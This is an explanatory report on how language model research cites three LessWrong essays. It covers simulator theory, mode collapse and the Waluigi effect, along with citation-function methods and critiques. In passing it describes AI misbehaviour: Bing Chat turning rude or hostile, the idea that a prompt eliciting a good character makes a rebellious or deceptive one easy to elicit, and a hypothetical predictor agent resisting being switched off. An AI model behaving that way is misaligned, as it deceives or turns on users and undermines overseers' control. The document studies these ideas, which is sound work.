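# How language model research has cited the essays "Simulators", "Mysteries of mode collapse" and "The Waluigi Effect"

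## The three essays and the language models they describe

*Simulators*, *Mysteries of mode collapse* and *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* are essays about the behaviour of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Two authors, writing as janus and Cleo Nardo, posted them on the internet forum LessWrong between September 2022 and March 2023. The essays gave researchers several terms. *Simulators* describes a language model as a *simulator* that generates characters, or *simulacra*. *Mode collapse* is a sharp narrowing of a model's outputs onto a few answers or patterns. The *Waluigi effect*, named after the rival of the video-game character Luigi, is the claim that training a model to have a desirable property makes the opposite property easier to elicit. These terms have since appeared in research papers on role play, chatbots' personalities, the sameness of their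 answers, and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safety training.

The three essays are forum posts, published without peer review. Their value as citations in a paper depends partly on this form of publication and partly on how language models work.

### Predicting and sampling text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Developers train it on existing text, much of it from the internet, by testing its prediction at each position. The sentence "The answer is a question", an example from *Simulators*, gives the model four exercises. After "The" the right token is "answer", after "The answer" it is "is", and so on. The penalty for each exercise is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right token. Training adjusts the model's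 internal numbers to lower the average penalty.

This penalty is lowest on average when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. Suppose a phrase continues with one word in 70% of texts and with another in the remaining 30%. A model that assigns those probabilities has an average penalty of 0.61 (using natural logarithms). A model that assigns 99% to the more common word and 1% to the other has an average penalty of 1.39, because its penalty is very large whenever the less common word appears. So when a text could continue in several ways, a good predictor spreads its probability over all of them.

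A program generates text from a language model by sampling. It draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Each token drawn affects the later predictions, so two runs from the same opening can diverge within a few words and become quite different stories.

The person running the program can also set a *temperature*, T, which changes the odds before each draw. The program raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. If the model gives two candidate tokens 80% and 20%, a temperature of 0.5 changes those to about 94% and 6%, and a temperature of 2 changes them to about 67% and 33%. At a temperature of 0, the program always picks the most likely token. Someone who sees a chatbot repeat itself may well suspect a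 low temperature, and janus discussed that suspicion in the second essay.

### From base model to assistant

A model that has had only this training is a *base model*. It continues text, and answering a question is only one way of continuing it. Nardo explains in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* that plain questions still work fairly well because correct answers often follow questions on the internet. Wrong answers often follow them too, so a faithful predictor of internet text may complete "Which colour will anger a bull?" with "Red", which is what people commonly write. A base model may also add more questions, or treat the question as the first line of a story.

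Users of base models learned to work around this by writing a scene. In Nardo's example, the prompt describes Alice, a character in an Oxford library, as a smart, honest, helpful and harmless assistant, and has another character ask her the question. The model then predicts the reply of a person who fits that description, and such a person is more likely to be right.

Developers can build such a character into the model. *Post-training* is all the training that comes after next-token prediction and turns a base model into an assistant. *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024) describes a drawback as well as a benefit. Early models, trained on unfiltered and discordant text, had incoherent personalities. This made them awkward to talk to but useful for sampling literature from many perspectives. Later work let researchers impose a consistent persona, a stable set of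 traits that a model displays.

Two kinds of post-training matter for the essays. In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers continue training the model to predict text, but on a much smaller set of examples that show the behaviour they want. OpenAI trained its model text-davinci-002 this way, using demonstration answers written by people and model outputs that human raters had given the top score of 7 out of 7.

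*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, replaces the exercise. People score or compare a model's responses, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. They then adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher predicted scores. In a common version, training pushes up the average value of

r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x. The second term is a penalty, weighted by β, on the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which measures how far the probabilities of the model in training (π) have moved from those it started with (π₀).

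To see the effect of β, suppose a model has only two possible responses to a prompt. It gives the first 30% of the time, and the reward model scores that one 0.1 higher than the other. Training that reaches the optimum raises the first response's probability to about 32% if β is 1, and to more than 98% if β is 0.02, so a slight preference among raters can become a near-certainty in the model. The reward also scores each response separately, so training doesn't reward a model for giving different users different answers. This made it natural to suspect RLHF when assistants turned out to be repetitive, although supervised fine-tuning on top-rated answers can narrow a model as well.

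### The essays and the models of their day

In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, the model behind much of the thinking in the first two essays. By 2022 customers could choose between davinci, the base model, and instruction-tuned versions such as text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had post-trained to follow instructions. Before ChatGPT was released, people who wanted to know how these models behaved, including janus, often spent long hours giving them the opening of a text and reading how they continued it.

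janus posted *Simulators* on 2 September 2022. It argues that a model trained purely to predict text is best understood as a simulator, which can generate characters with all sorts of goals and has no aim among them. Older categories from writing on AI safety, such as the agent that pursues a goal or the oracle that answers questions, fit such a model badly on this view, because the right prompt can make it behave like either.

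*Mysteries of mode collapse* followed two months later. The copy on the website of Conjecture, the AI safety company where janus then worked, is dated 8 November 2022. The essay compares outputs of davinci and text-davinci-002 and reports that the instruction-tuned model often gave nearly the same answer repeatedly, returning to it even after janus had rewritten part of the text. janus called such patterns *attractors* and attributed them to RLHF, then added a correction after learning that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF.

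*Simulators* and *Mysteries of mode collapse* both came out before OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. After the launch, most people who used a language model used an assistant, and few saw the raw text predictor that *Simulators* describes. Alexander (2023) still found the essay's terms useful for the new chatbot. In *Janus' simulators*, posted on the blog Astral Codex Ten in January 2023, he explained the terms and treated ChatGPT's helpful assistant as one more character that the simulator plays.

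In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, also known as Sydney, a chatbot in its search engine. Users soon published conversations in which it turned rude or hostile. Nardo drew on those conversations for much of the observational evidence in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, posted in early March. Nardo argues that a prompt or training run that produces a well-behaved character also makes its rebellious opposite easy to elicit, since stories and forum rules so often pair the two. Nardo also conjectures that a long conversation will tend to end with the model playing the opposite character, and that RLHF will not remove that character.

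The three essays are not fully independent of one another, so a paper that cites all three is not citing three separate sources of evidence. In "The Waluigi Effect", Nardo states a "quasi-formal" version of janus's simulator theory and reasons from it, cites the mode collapse observations as preliminary support, and thanks janus for comments.

The essays also describe particular systems at a particular time. Researchers have to test whether an observation about text-davinci-002, a 2022 model, holds for another model. *Simulators* makes a more general argument, but it too is about models trained only on prediction, while papers that borrow its terms often study assistants that have had a good deal of post-training.

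### Forum posts and research papers

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009 as a community blog about human reasoning. He was already a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, and many of the readers he attracted were interested in both subjects. In 2018 the LessWrong team opened the AI Alignment Forum, a site for research on alignment, which means making AI systems act in line with human values. According to the forum's 2021 *Welcome & FAQ!*, about 50 to 100 members could post there directly. Anyone else could submit a text and expect a decision within three days. Everything that appeared on the forum also appeared on LessWrong.

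The founders knew they were giving up the benefits of journals and conferences. The FAQ says these might once have been the best way to spread such work, but that a young field would do better with immediate publication and reader ratings of quality, which it calls "peer review", in quotation marks. It also sets a standard for content that is sensible for a conversation but low for a research finding, since posts need only be roughly what a researcher would bring up with a colleague in the lab.

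LessWrong asks users to vote a post up when they want to see more posts like it, and it gives more weight to votes from users whose own writing has scored well. So a high score shows that established members of the community valued a post, but not that anyone checked its claims as a referee would. Moderators look over new posts, mostly to sort them and keep out spam. They also choose about three a week to feature, and they chose *Simulators*.

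Any checking happens mostly in the comments, after publication, and it can be very good. *Simulators* cites the Decision Transformer, a system that treats choosing actions as a prediction problem, as proof that a predictor can far outdo the examples it learned from. A researcher whose team had run experiments with the system replied that this was wrong, because when trained only on random data it reached 4% of the performance it achieved with expert data. The claim is still in the essay, so readers who skip the comments won't see the correction. Nardo also conceded a mathematical point to commenters but left the passage unchanged.

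Authors can also change a post after others have cited it. janus first published the second essay as "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF", then later removed the last three words from the title and added a correction at the top without changing the body. A paper that cited the early version for its claims about RLHF now directs readers to a page that begins with a retraction of part of those claims. Nardo's essay also contains a passage marked as a later edit. Preprint servers such as arXiv, where machine-learning researchers post papers before any review, do not referee papers either, so posts and papers differ less in this field than in most. However, those servers keep each numbered version, so a citation can specify the one its author read.

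Papers cite these forum posts partly because the ideas in them often appeared nowhere else. *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), a survey of the field, notes that alignment researchers spread their ideas over several media to exchange them faster, which makes the research hard for newcomers to follow. Bing Chat came out less than half a year after the first essay, and a journal article begun in September 2022 could easily have appeared after the models it described had been replaced. Scholarly courtesy is another reason, since a researcher who uses the word "simulacrum" in janus's sense should cite janus whether or not the theory behind the word is right.

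*Citability of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum*, a post from January 2023, complains that neither forum had simple support for citing its contents in academic papers. It was also unclear what kind of source a post was. In *How to cite LessWrong as an academic source*, a student asked in 2024 how to justify using LessWrong in a dissertation. Someone replied by asking which posts the student meant and for what purpose, and added that some posts resemble primary sources, while others are closer to unreviewed papers, news reports or textbook chapters.

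*Mysteries of mode collapse* is largely a record of things janus saw a model do, which another researcher could try to reproduce. *Simulators* mostly proposes a way of thinking and a set of terms for it; janus wrote that its purpose was to capture an object in words. *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* offers an explanation and a forecast, with a handful of cases. A paper might cite the first for an observation, the second for a term, or the third for a hypothesis to test. The bibliography entry would look the same each time, so only the sentence around the citation can show whether any of the paper's claims rest on the essay.

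## What it means to cite an essay as evidence or as framing

A paper might cite *Mysteries of mode collapse* as evidence by writing "RLHF reduces diversity (janus, 2022)". Without the citation, that sentence would be an unsupported assertion. Another paper might cite the essay as framing by describing "a narrowing that janus (2022) called mode collapse". Removing that citation would deny janus some credit, but the paper would lose no support, because the evidence for the narrowing has to be elsewhere in the paper.

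Under the deletion test, a citation is an *evidence citation* if removing it, and changing nothing else, would leave a factual claim in the paper with less support. In a *framing citation*, the paper credits the essay with a word, a metaphor or a motivation, and none of the paper's findings depend on the essay.

In a *test citation*, the paper tests, measures or formalises a claim from the essay, as in "janus (2022) reported that text-davinci-002 returns to the same answer after edits; we measure how often five newer models do so." Deleting the citation would hide where the hypothesis came from, but the result depends on the new measurements. A *list citation* only names the essay among other reading or public discussion, as in "Bloggers have also written about repetitive chatbots (janus, 2022)." These example sentences are invented, as are the others below that cite janus.

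The deletion test would turn most framing citations into evidence citations if applied too literally. "Mysteries of mode collapse" is evidence that janus used the term "mode collapse" and that bloggers have written about repetitive chatbots. The deletion test therefore covers only claims about something other than the essay and its reception, which here nearly always means claims about language models. A reader also has to look past the citing sentence to recognise a test citation, since a paper can announce a test in its introduction and never run it. In that case the essay served as motivation, and the citation is framing.

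### Hard cases

The sentence "RLHF causes mode collapse (janus, 2022)" borrows a term and makes a causal claim. It helps to label these separately, with the citation as framing for the term and as evidence for the claim. If the sentence can have only one label, it should be evidence, because the paper could be wrong about the causal claim. The citation's position gives a hint, though authors don't place citations consistently. In "Mode collapse (janus, 2022) is common in assistants", the citation seems to credit the term and leave the claim about assistants unsupported, whereas a citation at the end of the sentence seems to cover the claim. *MultiCite* (2021), a collection of 12,653 labelled citations from 1,193 papers on language processing, allows for these difficulties by giving a citation more than one label when needed and letting its context run over several sentences.

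Suppose a paper states that post-training reduces the diversity of outputs, and cites an essay by janus alongside three experiments. Removing any one of the four citations leaves three to support the claim, so testing them one at a time would wrongly suggest that none is evidence. Removing all four leaves the claim unsupported, which shows that the paper cites them as evidence as a group. Removing only the essay then shows how much the paper relies on it, which here is very little. But if the three experimental papers tested something else and took the claim about diversity from janus, the paper has only one source for the claim, cited once directly and three times through other papers.

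Papers can also state a claim with more certainty as they repeat it. One paper might say that RLHF "may" narrow outputs and cite janus. A year later, another might say that RLHF "is known to" narrow them and cite the earlier paper, although nobody has run an experiment in between. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer*, a review of the evidence for removing secondary tumours from the lungs, describes this pattern among surgeons as "conversion of hypothesis into fact through citation alone", a phrase from Greenberg, who studies citation networks.

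*Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* traced the citations for two familiar figures, one about food and one about water, back to their origins. For the food figure, 40% of the citation paths ended at a document that did not contain the claim, and another 40% ended at one that made the claim without data or a source. For the water figure, both shares were 30%. Distortion also seems to compound. *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (2025) used 13 million sentence pairs to measure how faithfully papers report earlier findings. When one paper reported a finding loosely, later papers that cited both it and the original reported the finding even less faithfully.

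Hardening a claim to "known" could be fair if someone has since run the experiment, although the citation should then go to the experiment. So each citation needs a label based on its own wording and date. Dates matter particularly for *Mysteries of mode collapse*, because citing it for a claim about RLHF was a more excusable mistake before janus added the correction than afterwards.

In the last hard case, a paper treats a language model as a simulator of characters, but its authors learned the idea from a later article and cite that instead of the essay. *Significance and implications of accurate and proper citations in clinical research studies* uses the term "secondary citation" for the same practice with facts, where an author cites a paper that itself only cites the fact. Readers then can't see how thin the support for the fact is, whereas with a metaphor the harm is that the wrong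 person gets the credit. A paper that cites only the later article doesn't count as citing the essay, and its vocabulary alone is weak evidence of influence, since people wrote about personas and role play long before 2022.

### Research on citation function

Researchers have sorted citations by purpose for decades. In 1975 Moravcsik and Murugesan found that 40% of the citations in their sample were perfunctory, meaning that the reader didn't need the cited work to understand the article. In 1977 Ina Spiegel-Rüsing examined 2,309 citations and put 80% in a category for sources that substantiate a statement or point to further information.

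Later researchers wanted categories that different people, and eventually programs, would apply in the same way. Teufel, Siddharthan and Tidhar (2006), in *An annotation scheme for citation function*, proposed twelve. One marks a weakness in the cited work and four mark contrasts or comparisons. Six are positive, for work that the authors start from, use, modify, take as motivation, resemble, or find in mutual support with their own. Everything else is neutral. The three of them independently labelled 548 citations in 26 conference papers and measured their agreement with kappa,

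κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E)),

where P(A) is the share of cases on which annotators agree and P(E) is the share on which they would agree by chance. They reached .72. Given how often each category occurred, chance agreement would have been about 42%, so a kappa of .72 corresponds to actual agreement on about 84% of citations. That is good for twelve categories, but the annotators had also designed the scheme, and strangers to it might do worse.

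The category closest to evidence, mutual support, had the lowest agreement of all, with a kappa of .268, but that figure is unreliable because the category contained only 1.1% of the citations, or about six. The contrast with Spiegel-Rüsing's 80% is more informative. It arises at least partly because Teufel and colleagues recognised a function only if the text signalled it with a phrase such as "better" or "used by us", and they classed 62.7% of citations as neutral. One of their examples of a neutral citation is a reference to Salton and McGill in a sentence stating that two measures of similarity are commonly used in information retrieval. Under the deletion test this is an evidence citation, because the reference is the statement's only support.

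Most of the disagreement was over whether a citation had a specific function or was neutral. Merging the twelve categories into four raised kappa only to .76. Separating evidence from framing will probably lead to the same kind of disagreement, because authors rarely say that they are relying on a source.

Jurgens, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Evolution of a Scientific Field through Citation Frames*, reduced the list to six functions: background, motivation, use, extension, comparison or contrast, and future work. Two trained annotators labelled every citation, and the team then settled their disagreements. The resulting dataset, ACL-ARC, has 1,969 citations, about half of them labelled as background.

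*Structural Scaffolds for Citation Intent Classification in Scientific Publications* (Cohan, Ammar and colleagues, 2019) uses only three categories (background, method and comparison of results). Its dataset, SciCite, contains 11,020 citations, most of them labelled through crowdsourcing. An expert who relabelled 100 of the citations agreed with the crowd on 86%, though the team had already removed those on which the crowd was divided.

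Neither dataset separates evidence from framing. Cohan and colleagues use "Recent evidence suggests that co-occurring alexithymia may explain deficits" as an example of the background label, and "RLHF reduces diversity (janus, 2022)" has much the same form. The sentence about a narrowing that janus called mode collapse would probably be labeled background too. Even if a program labeled every citation in SciCite correctly, the labels would not help determine whether a paper relied on an essay.

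Programs don't label all citations correctly. In *Automatic classification of citation function*, Teufel, Siddharthan and Tidhar reported a classifier that agreed with a human annotator on 77% of 2,829 citations (kappa = .57). Later work mostly reports macro-F1. The F1 score for a category combines the share of the program's labels for that category that are right with the share of the category's true cases that it finds. Macro-F1 averages these scores with equal weight, so rare categories count as much as common ones.

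| Method | ACL-ARC (six categories) | SciCite (three categories) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed features, 2018 | 53 | – |
| Neural network, 2019 | 68 | 84 |
| Best prompted open model, 2025 study | 65 | 78 |
| Best prompted open model, 2026 study | 62 | 76 |
| Small fine-tuned model, 2026 study | 70 | 85 |
| CiteFusion, a combination of fine-tuned models, 2025 | 76 | 90 |

The results for 2018 and 2019 come from the teams that built the two datasets. *Can LLMs Predict Citation Intent?* (Koloveas, Chatzopoulos and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve open language models with instructions and examples in the prompt. *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?* (Bezerra and Amancio, 2026) tested eight more, trained smaller models for comparison, and listed CiteFusion's scores as the best published. The studies did not all score the same citations, so gaps of two or three points mean little, but fine-tuning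 still clearly beats prompting on SciCite. The prompted models were small enough to run on a single machine, and neither study included commercial models, so the table doesn't show what the strongest models of 2026 could do.

Bezerra and Amancio also tested the models without the citing sentence. The models scored between 9 and 35 when given only the author names from the citing and cited papers, and providing abstracts did not make up for the missing sentence either.

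In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a commercial model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, to label citations as supporting, contrasting or merely mentioning. On a test set of 90 sentences, its labels matched the majority of three human annotators 73% of the time, a kappa of .60. That is barely above the .58 the 2006 classifier reached on a similar three-way split, although that classifier was trained on thousands of labelled examples and Gemini was given only a prompt. A second model, from DeepSeek, agreed with Gemini at a kappa of .52 on sentences written by people, and 92% of the models' disagreements involved the "mentioning" category.

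Gemini classified 21% of citations in 1,746 language-processing papers from 2025 as supporting, 19% as contrasting and 60% as mentioning. "Supporting" here includes borrowing a method that suits the paper, and "mentioning" includes background facts that may have no other support, so the 21% is not the share of citations used as evidence.

### What the essay contains and what the paper takes from it

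The deletion test shows whether a paper relied on an essay, but not whether that reliance was justified. *Micropublications*, a model for recording the structure of scientific arguments, makes a related distinction with two terms from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. The *warrant* is the stated reason for believing a claim, and it is presented as a summary of the *backing*, which is the cited document itself. A paper can state its warrant clearly even when the backing is poor.

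A forum essay can support its claims with logs, arguments or anecdotes. A log of a model's outputs, with the prompt and the settings, shows that a particular model produced those outputs. It can't show by itself what caused the behaviour, and other researchers can repeat the exercise only while the company keeps the model available. An argument's conclusion is only as secure as its premises. A paper can legitimately cite an argument in support of a claim, but shouldn't present it as an observation. An anecdote, such as a user's screenshot of a strange conversation, can show that something is possible, but it is almost no evidence of how often that thing happens, because people don't publish their dull conversations.

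A paper that takes only a word from an essay cites it as framing, even if the essay is full of careful logs, while a paper that rests a general claim about chatbots on one screenshot from an essay cites it as evidence. The sentence "RLHF reduces diversity (janus, 2022)" cites "Mysteries of mode collapse" as its only evidence. The essay can't support that claim, because text-davinci-002, the model whose outputs janus logged, had not gone through RLHF. The citation still counts as evidence rather than framing, because the paper uses the essay to back a factual claim.

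Such mismatches are fairly common with journal articles. According to *MyCites*, a proposal for marking inaccurate citations, Todd and colleagues checked 306 citations in ecology and found that in 7.2% the source did not support the claim at all. In another 11.1%, the source could also be read in other ways, including the opposite way.

### How the sample was found

The papers discussed in later sections came from searches, not from a random sample of all papers that cite the three essays. They can show, for instance, that an individual paper relied on an essay for a certain claim, but a percentage calculated from them would not reliably describe the field.

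The searches probably also over-represent framing citations, because looking for a distinctive word such as "simulacra" finds papers that borrowed the word. A paper that cites an essay as evidence might do so only once, in a numbered reference at the end of a factual sentence, which is much harder to find. References to *Mysteries of mode collapse* are also easy to miss, because their titles and web addresses vary. Even if no paper in the sample uses an essay as its only support for a claim, such papers may exist.

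No second annotator has checked the labels, so there is no agreement score (kappa) to report. The wording of a citing sentence is also an imperfect record of what its authors thought. Liu and colleagues removed citing sentences from papers and asked six language models to fill the gaps. Between 11% and 17% of each model's citations were contrasting, compared with 19% of the human authors' citations. The models replaced critical sentences with supportive ones in 12.5% to 31% of cases, depending on the model. Researchers now often draft with such models, so a friendly mention of an essay in a recent paper may be partly due to the model.

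## The claim that a language model is a simulator of characters

In *Simulators*, janus reasons from how developers train a base model to a claim about who is speaking when the model writes. Some of the steps are definitions, which no experiment could overturn. The others are arguments and observations, and a paper that cites the essay as evidence must be relying on those.

### From prediction to characters

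The argument begins with the training objective. A base model's average penalty is lowest when its probabilities match those of the text it learns from, and janus calls this matching the *simulation objective*. The mathematics is standard, but critics later objected to janus's choice of name.

A program that samples text token by token applies one rule repeatedly to a changing state, much as a physics program moves planets forward a second at a time. janus calls this process a simulation, and defines a *simulator* as any model trained to predict data of this kind, whether the data are words, pixels or positions in a game. GPT-3 is a simulator by this definition, but so is a table of how often each letter follows the previous few, which Claude Shannon described using to generate text in 1951. janus agreed in the comments that such tables are simulators. A letter table produces near-gibberish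 that depicts no one with goals, so meeting the definition isn't enough to show that a model simulates characters.

"Simulators" bases its description of characters on what janus observed while using GPT-3 to generate stories of up to hundreds of pages. janus reports that the characters plan and argue, that several with conflicting aims can share a scene, and that they can vanish when the scene changes. The essay includes few logs showing this, but it cites earlier reports that GPT-3's abilities depend on the prompt. In those reports, accuracy at sorting lists rose by 400% when the prompt was written as Python code, and accuracy on benchmarks rose by up to 30% when testers reordered the examples in the prompt.

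To describe this, janus separates a rule from the things that evolve under it. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, a "glider" is a pattern that crawls across the grid. Likewise, the model is the simulator and the characters are its simulacra. janus points out that when a student fails an exam, no one concludes that the laws of physics haven't mastered the course. This distinction is another definition, but it is useful because "Does GPT-3 know this fact?" may have different answers for different characters. The analogy has a gap, which janus acknowledges and leaves for a later post. Anything a GPT-3 character knows beyond the prompt has to come from the network, whereas the laws of physics contain no course material.

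The central argument is the *prediction orthogonality thesis*, which holds that a purely predictive model can simulate agents that have any goals and pursue them with any degree of skill, up to a limit set by the model's own power. There is no lower limit, because a good predictor can also predict bad chess. The thesis adapts an older one, that an agent of any intelligence can have any goal. If such agents are possible and their behaviour is predictable in principle, a predictor can reproduce that behaviour without sharing their goals.

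That seems right to me as a claim about what training rewards.

*Simulators* leaves open whether a trained network has picked up aims of its own. Its claims apply to GPT only "insofar as it is inner-aligned", that is, insofar as the network really pursues the objective that its developers trained it on. A paper can't cite the essay to show that base models have no goals, because janus comes close to assuming it.

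### Agents, oracles and tools

Earlier writing on AI safety had sorted hypothetical systems into a few types, several of them from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An agent acts to achieve a goal, an oracle gives true answers, a genie carries out commands, and a tool performs one specific task.

janus spends longest on the agent. Someone could describe GPT-3 as an agent that values accurate prediction, or, in a phrase janus attributes to the writer Gwern, as one that only cares about playing roles. Such an agent should want easier text to predict. It should write repetitive passages to get it, and resist anyone who tried to switch it off. But GPT-3 generates no text during its training. It predicts text that already exists, so training never rewards it for changing what comes next. janus concludes that GPT-3 roleplays without there being a roleplayer.

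The case against calling the model an oracle is that training rewards a false answer wherever people usually write one, so truth isn't the target. The case against calling it a tool or a genie is that its developers didn't train GPT-3 for any particular task, even though a user can prompt it to do a task or obey a command. All of these categories can fit a simulacrum without fitting the model.

The term *behaviour cloning*, training a program to copy a demonstrator, comes closest to describing GPT. janus grants that GPT is behaviour cloning, but objects that the term suggests a single demonstrator and that most prompts describe situations found nowhere in the training data. The essay's main example of a predictor outperforming its demonstrators is the Decision Transformer, but a researcher corrected that claim in the comments.

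The idea had precursors. *Simulators* quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who wrote shortly after GPT-3's release in 2020 that it was "more like a chameleon that can take the shape of many different agents". Chalmers suggested that perhaps those agents, rather than GPT-3, should be assessed for agency or consciousness. In *Multiversal views on language models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) called language models "multiverse generators" because one opening can branch into many stories, and they built a GPT-3 writing interface for exploring the branches. In another 2021 paper, *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, they reported that GPT-3 could do significantly better with no worked examples in the prompt than with several. They suggested that examples often help a model locate a task it has already learned, which is close to janus's view that a prompt selects what the model simulates.

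janus also added a note to the essay naming *Social Simulacra* as the first published work janus had seen that discusses GPT in these terms. A paper that merely treats a language model as many possible speakers could have got the idea from any of these.

### The mixture formula

A formula makes the claim easier to test. Nardo (2023), in *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, wrote the theory as a weighted average:

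p(next | context) = Σₛ P(s | context) · p(next | s, context).

Here s is a possible source of the text, such as a character. The source's weight, P(s | context), is its probability given the text so far, and p(next | s, context) is the probability that it would produce the next token. Bayes' rule updates the weights after each new token by multiplying each source's weight by the probability that the source would produce that token, then rescaling the weights to add up to one.

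Suppose the text is a quiz and the person answering is either an expert, who is right with probability 0.95, or a bluffer, who is right with probability 0.40. The two are equally likely at first. After one correct answer, the expert's probability is

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.40) = 0.70.

| Answers so far | Probability of the expert | Probability that the next answer is right |
|---|---|---|
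| None | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Right | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Right, right | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Wrong | 0.08 | 0.44 |

Wrong answers count for much more than right ones here. After one wrong answer, it takes three right answers to make the expert the more likely candidate again.

On this reading, a prompt is evidence about who is writing, which explains why describing a smart, honest assistant can improve a base model's answers. Flattery can backfire for the same reason. In *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, Nardo imagines a prompt about Jane, who has an IQ of 9,000. Hardly any truthful text describes such a person, so the prompt is evidence of bad fiction, in which supposed geniuses make stupid mistakes when the plot requires it.

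### Different characters, same predictions

In the comments under that essay, Nardo conceded that the theory has a serious problem. Many different sets of characters can produce the same predictions, which Nardo said makes the theory "either ill-defined, arbitrary, or trivial".

In the quiz, a single character could produce all the table's probabilities over two questions by starting with an accuracy of 0.675, then doing better after a success and worse after a failure. Four characters who read from fixed scripts could also produce them, with a probability of 0.53 for "right, right", 0.18 for "wrong, wrong" and 0.14 for each of the mixed scripts. A less artificial pair also works, in which one character is never wrong and has a starting probability of 0.42, and the other is right 44% of the time. No record of two answers could distinguish any of these from the expert and the bluffer.

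Nardo's *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* gives the example of a model that predicts 100 coin tosses. The model might be simulating a fair coin and two biased ones, or one coin that behaves fairly about 90% of the time, or 2¹⁰⁰ coins whose results are all fixed in advance. If nothing favours one description over another, then "the chatbot contains an honest character and a deceptive one" is only a way of describing its output probabilities, but the argument for the Waluigi effect depends on that statement meaning more.

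A long enough record does determine the mixture if every character must have a fixed accuracy and answer each question independently. The pair with the infallible member already differs slightly at three questions, giving three right answers a probability of 46.8% instead of 46.1%. But people in real text learn, get tired and lie. A liar who answers honestly until it matters doesn't meet these conditions, and liars are among the characters that safety researchers most want to find.

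Nardo also considers a pragmatic answer, which is to use whichever description helps people predict the model. On this view, if GPT-4 writes a dialogue between Caesar and Cicero, it contains a Caesar and a Cicero to the extent that historians of the late Roman Republic are the best people to predict what comes next. Nardo thinks this is true but wants something stronger, an objective structure in the model that singles out one description. Physicists face a similar problem when they divide a quantum state into parts. Nardo hopes to adapt their solutions but leaves the details for another article.

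### Looking inside the network

Experiments on networks offer another kind of answer. If part of a network tracks which author is writing, and changing that part changes the author, then the author is more than a convenient description. Andreas (2022) collected evidence of this sort in *Language Models as Agent Models*, which came out three months after *Simulators* and doesn't cite it. Andreas claims that language models sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced a text, and that these representations affect what the models write.

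Andreas's own experiment used an imaginary encyclopedia with three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe every statement in both sets, even those that contradict each other. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small network on them without author labels. Of the articles the network then generated, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author and 36% only with an O-type author, close to the equal shares in the training data. A linear classifier given the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the author type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average internal state for A-type articles, it generated A-type statements 89% of the time.

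This is close to a small-scale version of the mixture formula, and Andreas concludes, much as janus does, that the network as a whole has no coherent beliefs but can act like an author who does. However, the experimenter built the three authors into the data and knew what to look for. The result shows that a network can learn a preferred set of characters when there is one, but not how to find that set in a model trained on the internet.

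The other experiments in the paper come from earlier studies, and are more realistic but cover fewer aspects of a character. Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found one artificial neuron whose activity predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive. Holding the neuron at an extreme value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews. Li and colleagues, including Andreas, read facts about objects in a story from a model's internal state with up to 97% accuracy. When they edited that state to represent a beaker as empty instead of full, the model stopped writing instructions to pour it out.

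Lin and colleagues asked a model questions that people often answer wrongly online, changing only the prompt. The share of truthful answers rose from about 38% to 58% when the prompt introduced a Professor Smith who wanted to answer truthfully, and fell below 20% when the prompt was full of conspiracy theories. These results fit the claim that a language model simulates characters, but because nobody looked inside the model, they can't establish which characters are there.

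Andreas calls these findings "narrow slices" and lists failures, such as models losing track of objects after a negation. Even so, Andreas and the experiments themselves are better sources than *Simulators* for evidence that predictors represent features of an author.

### What the critics dispute

*LLMs cannot usefully be moral patients*, a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, said that its author had yet to see anyone disagree with *Simulators*. A commenter replied with examples of disagreement. Habryka had commented on *Simulators* that its "core thesis is wrong", Turner had called talk of simulation a source of false understanding, and Barnes and Greenblatt had each published a critical post.

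Habryka's main objection is that nothing in the training objective makes a model work by simulation. Suppose a web page prints a hash, a code that is easy to compute from a text but practically impossible to reverse, and then prints the text. The person who made the page had the text first. A model that simulated that person's actions would need the text before it could produce the hash, so simulating the writer doesn't help predict the page. Habryka expects models to do a lot of ordinary problem-solving that is unlike anything the writer was thinking.

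Defenders replied that the essay makes no claim about what happens inside the model. They said that the text is what evolves, and the model is the rule that extends it. Habryka answered that this leaves the word "simulator" with almost no meaning, since it would also cover AlphaZero, the game-playing program that looks ahead move by move. One defender responded that a base model learns to continue a text in the manner of whoever wrote the earlier part, whereas AlphaZero, given the first 20 moves of a game by the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, would not continue like Carlsen.

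The defenders have the better reading of the essay, but on that reading it makes only a modest claim, that one can predict what a base model will write by asking what sort of source would have written the text so far. Even janus later wrote that *Simulators* "mostly says obvious and uncontroversial things". Habryka had seen readers infer much more from it, for instance that models could never outperform people because they only simulate them. Citing the essay for a claim about a network's internal workings is a similar mistake.

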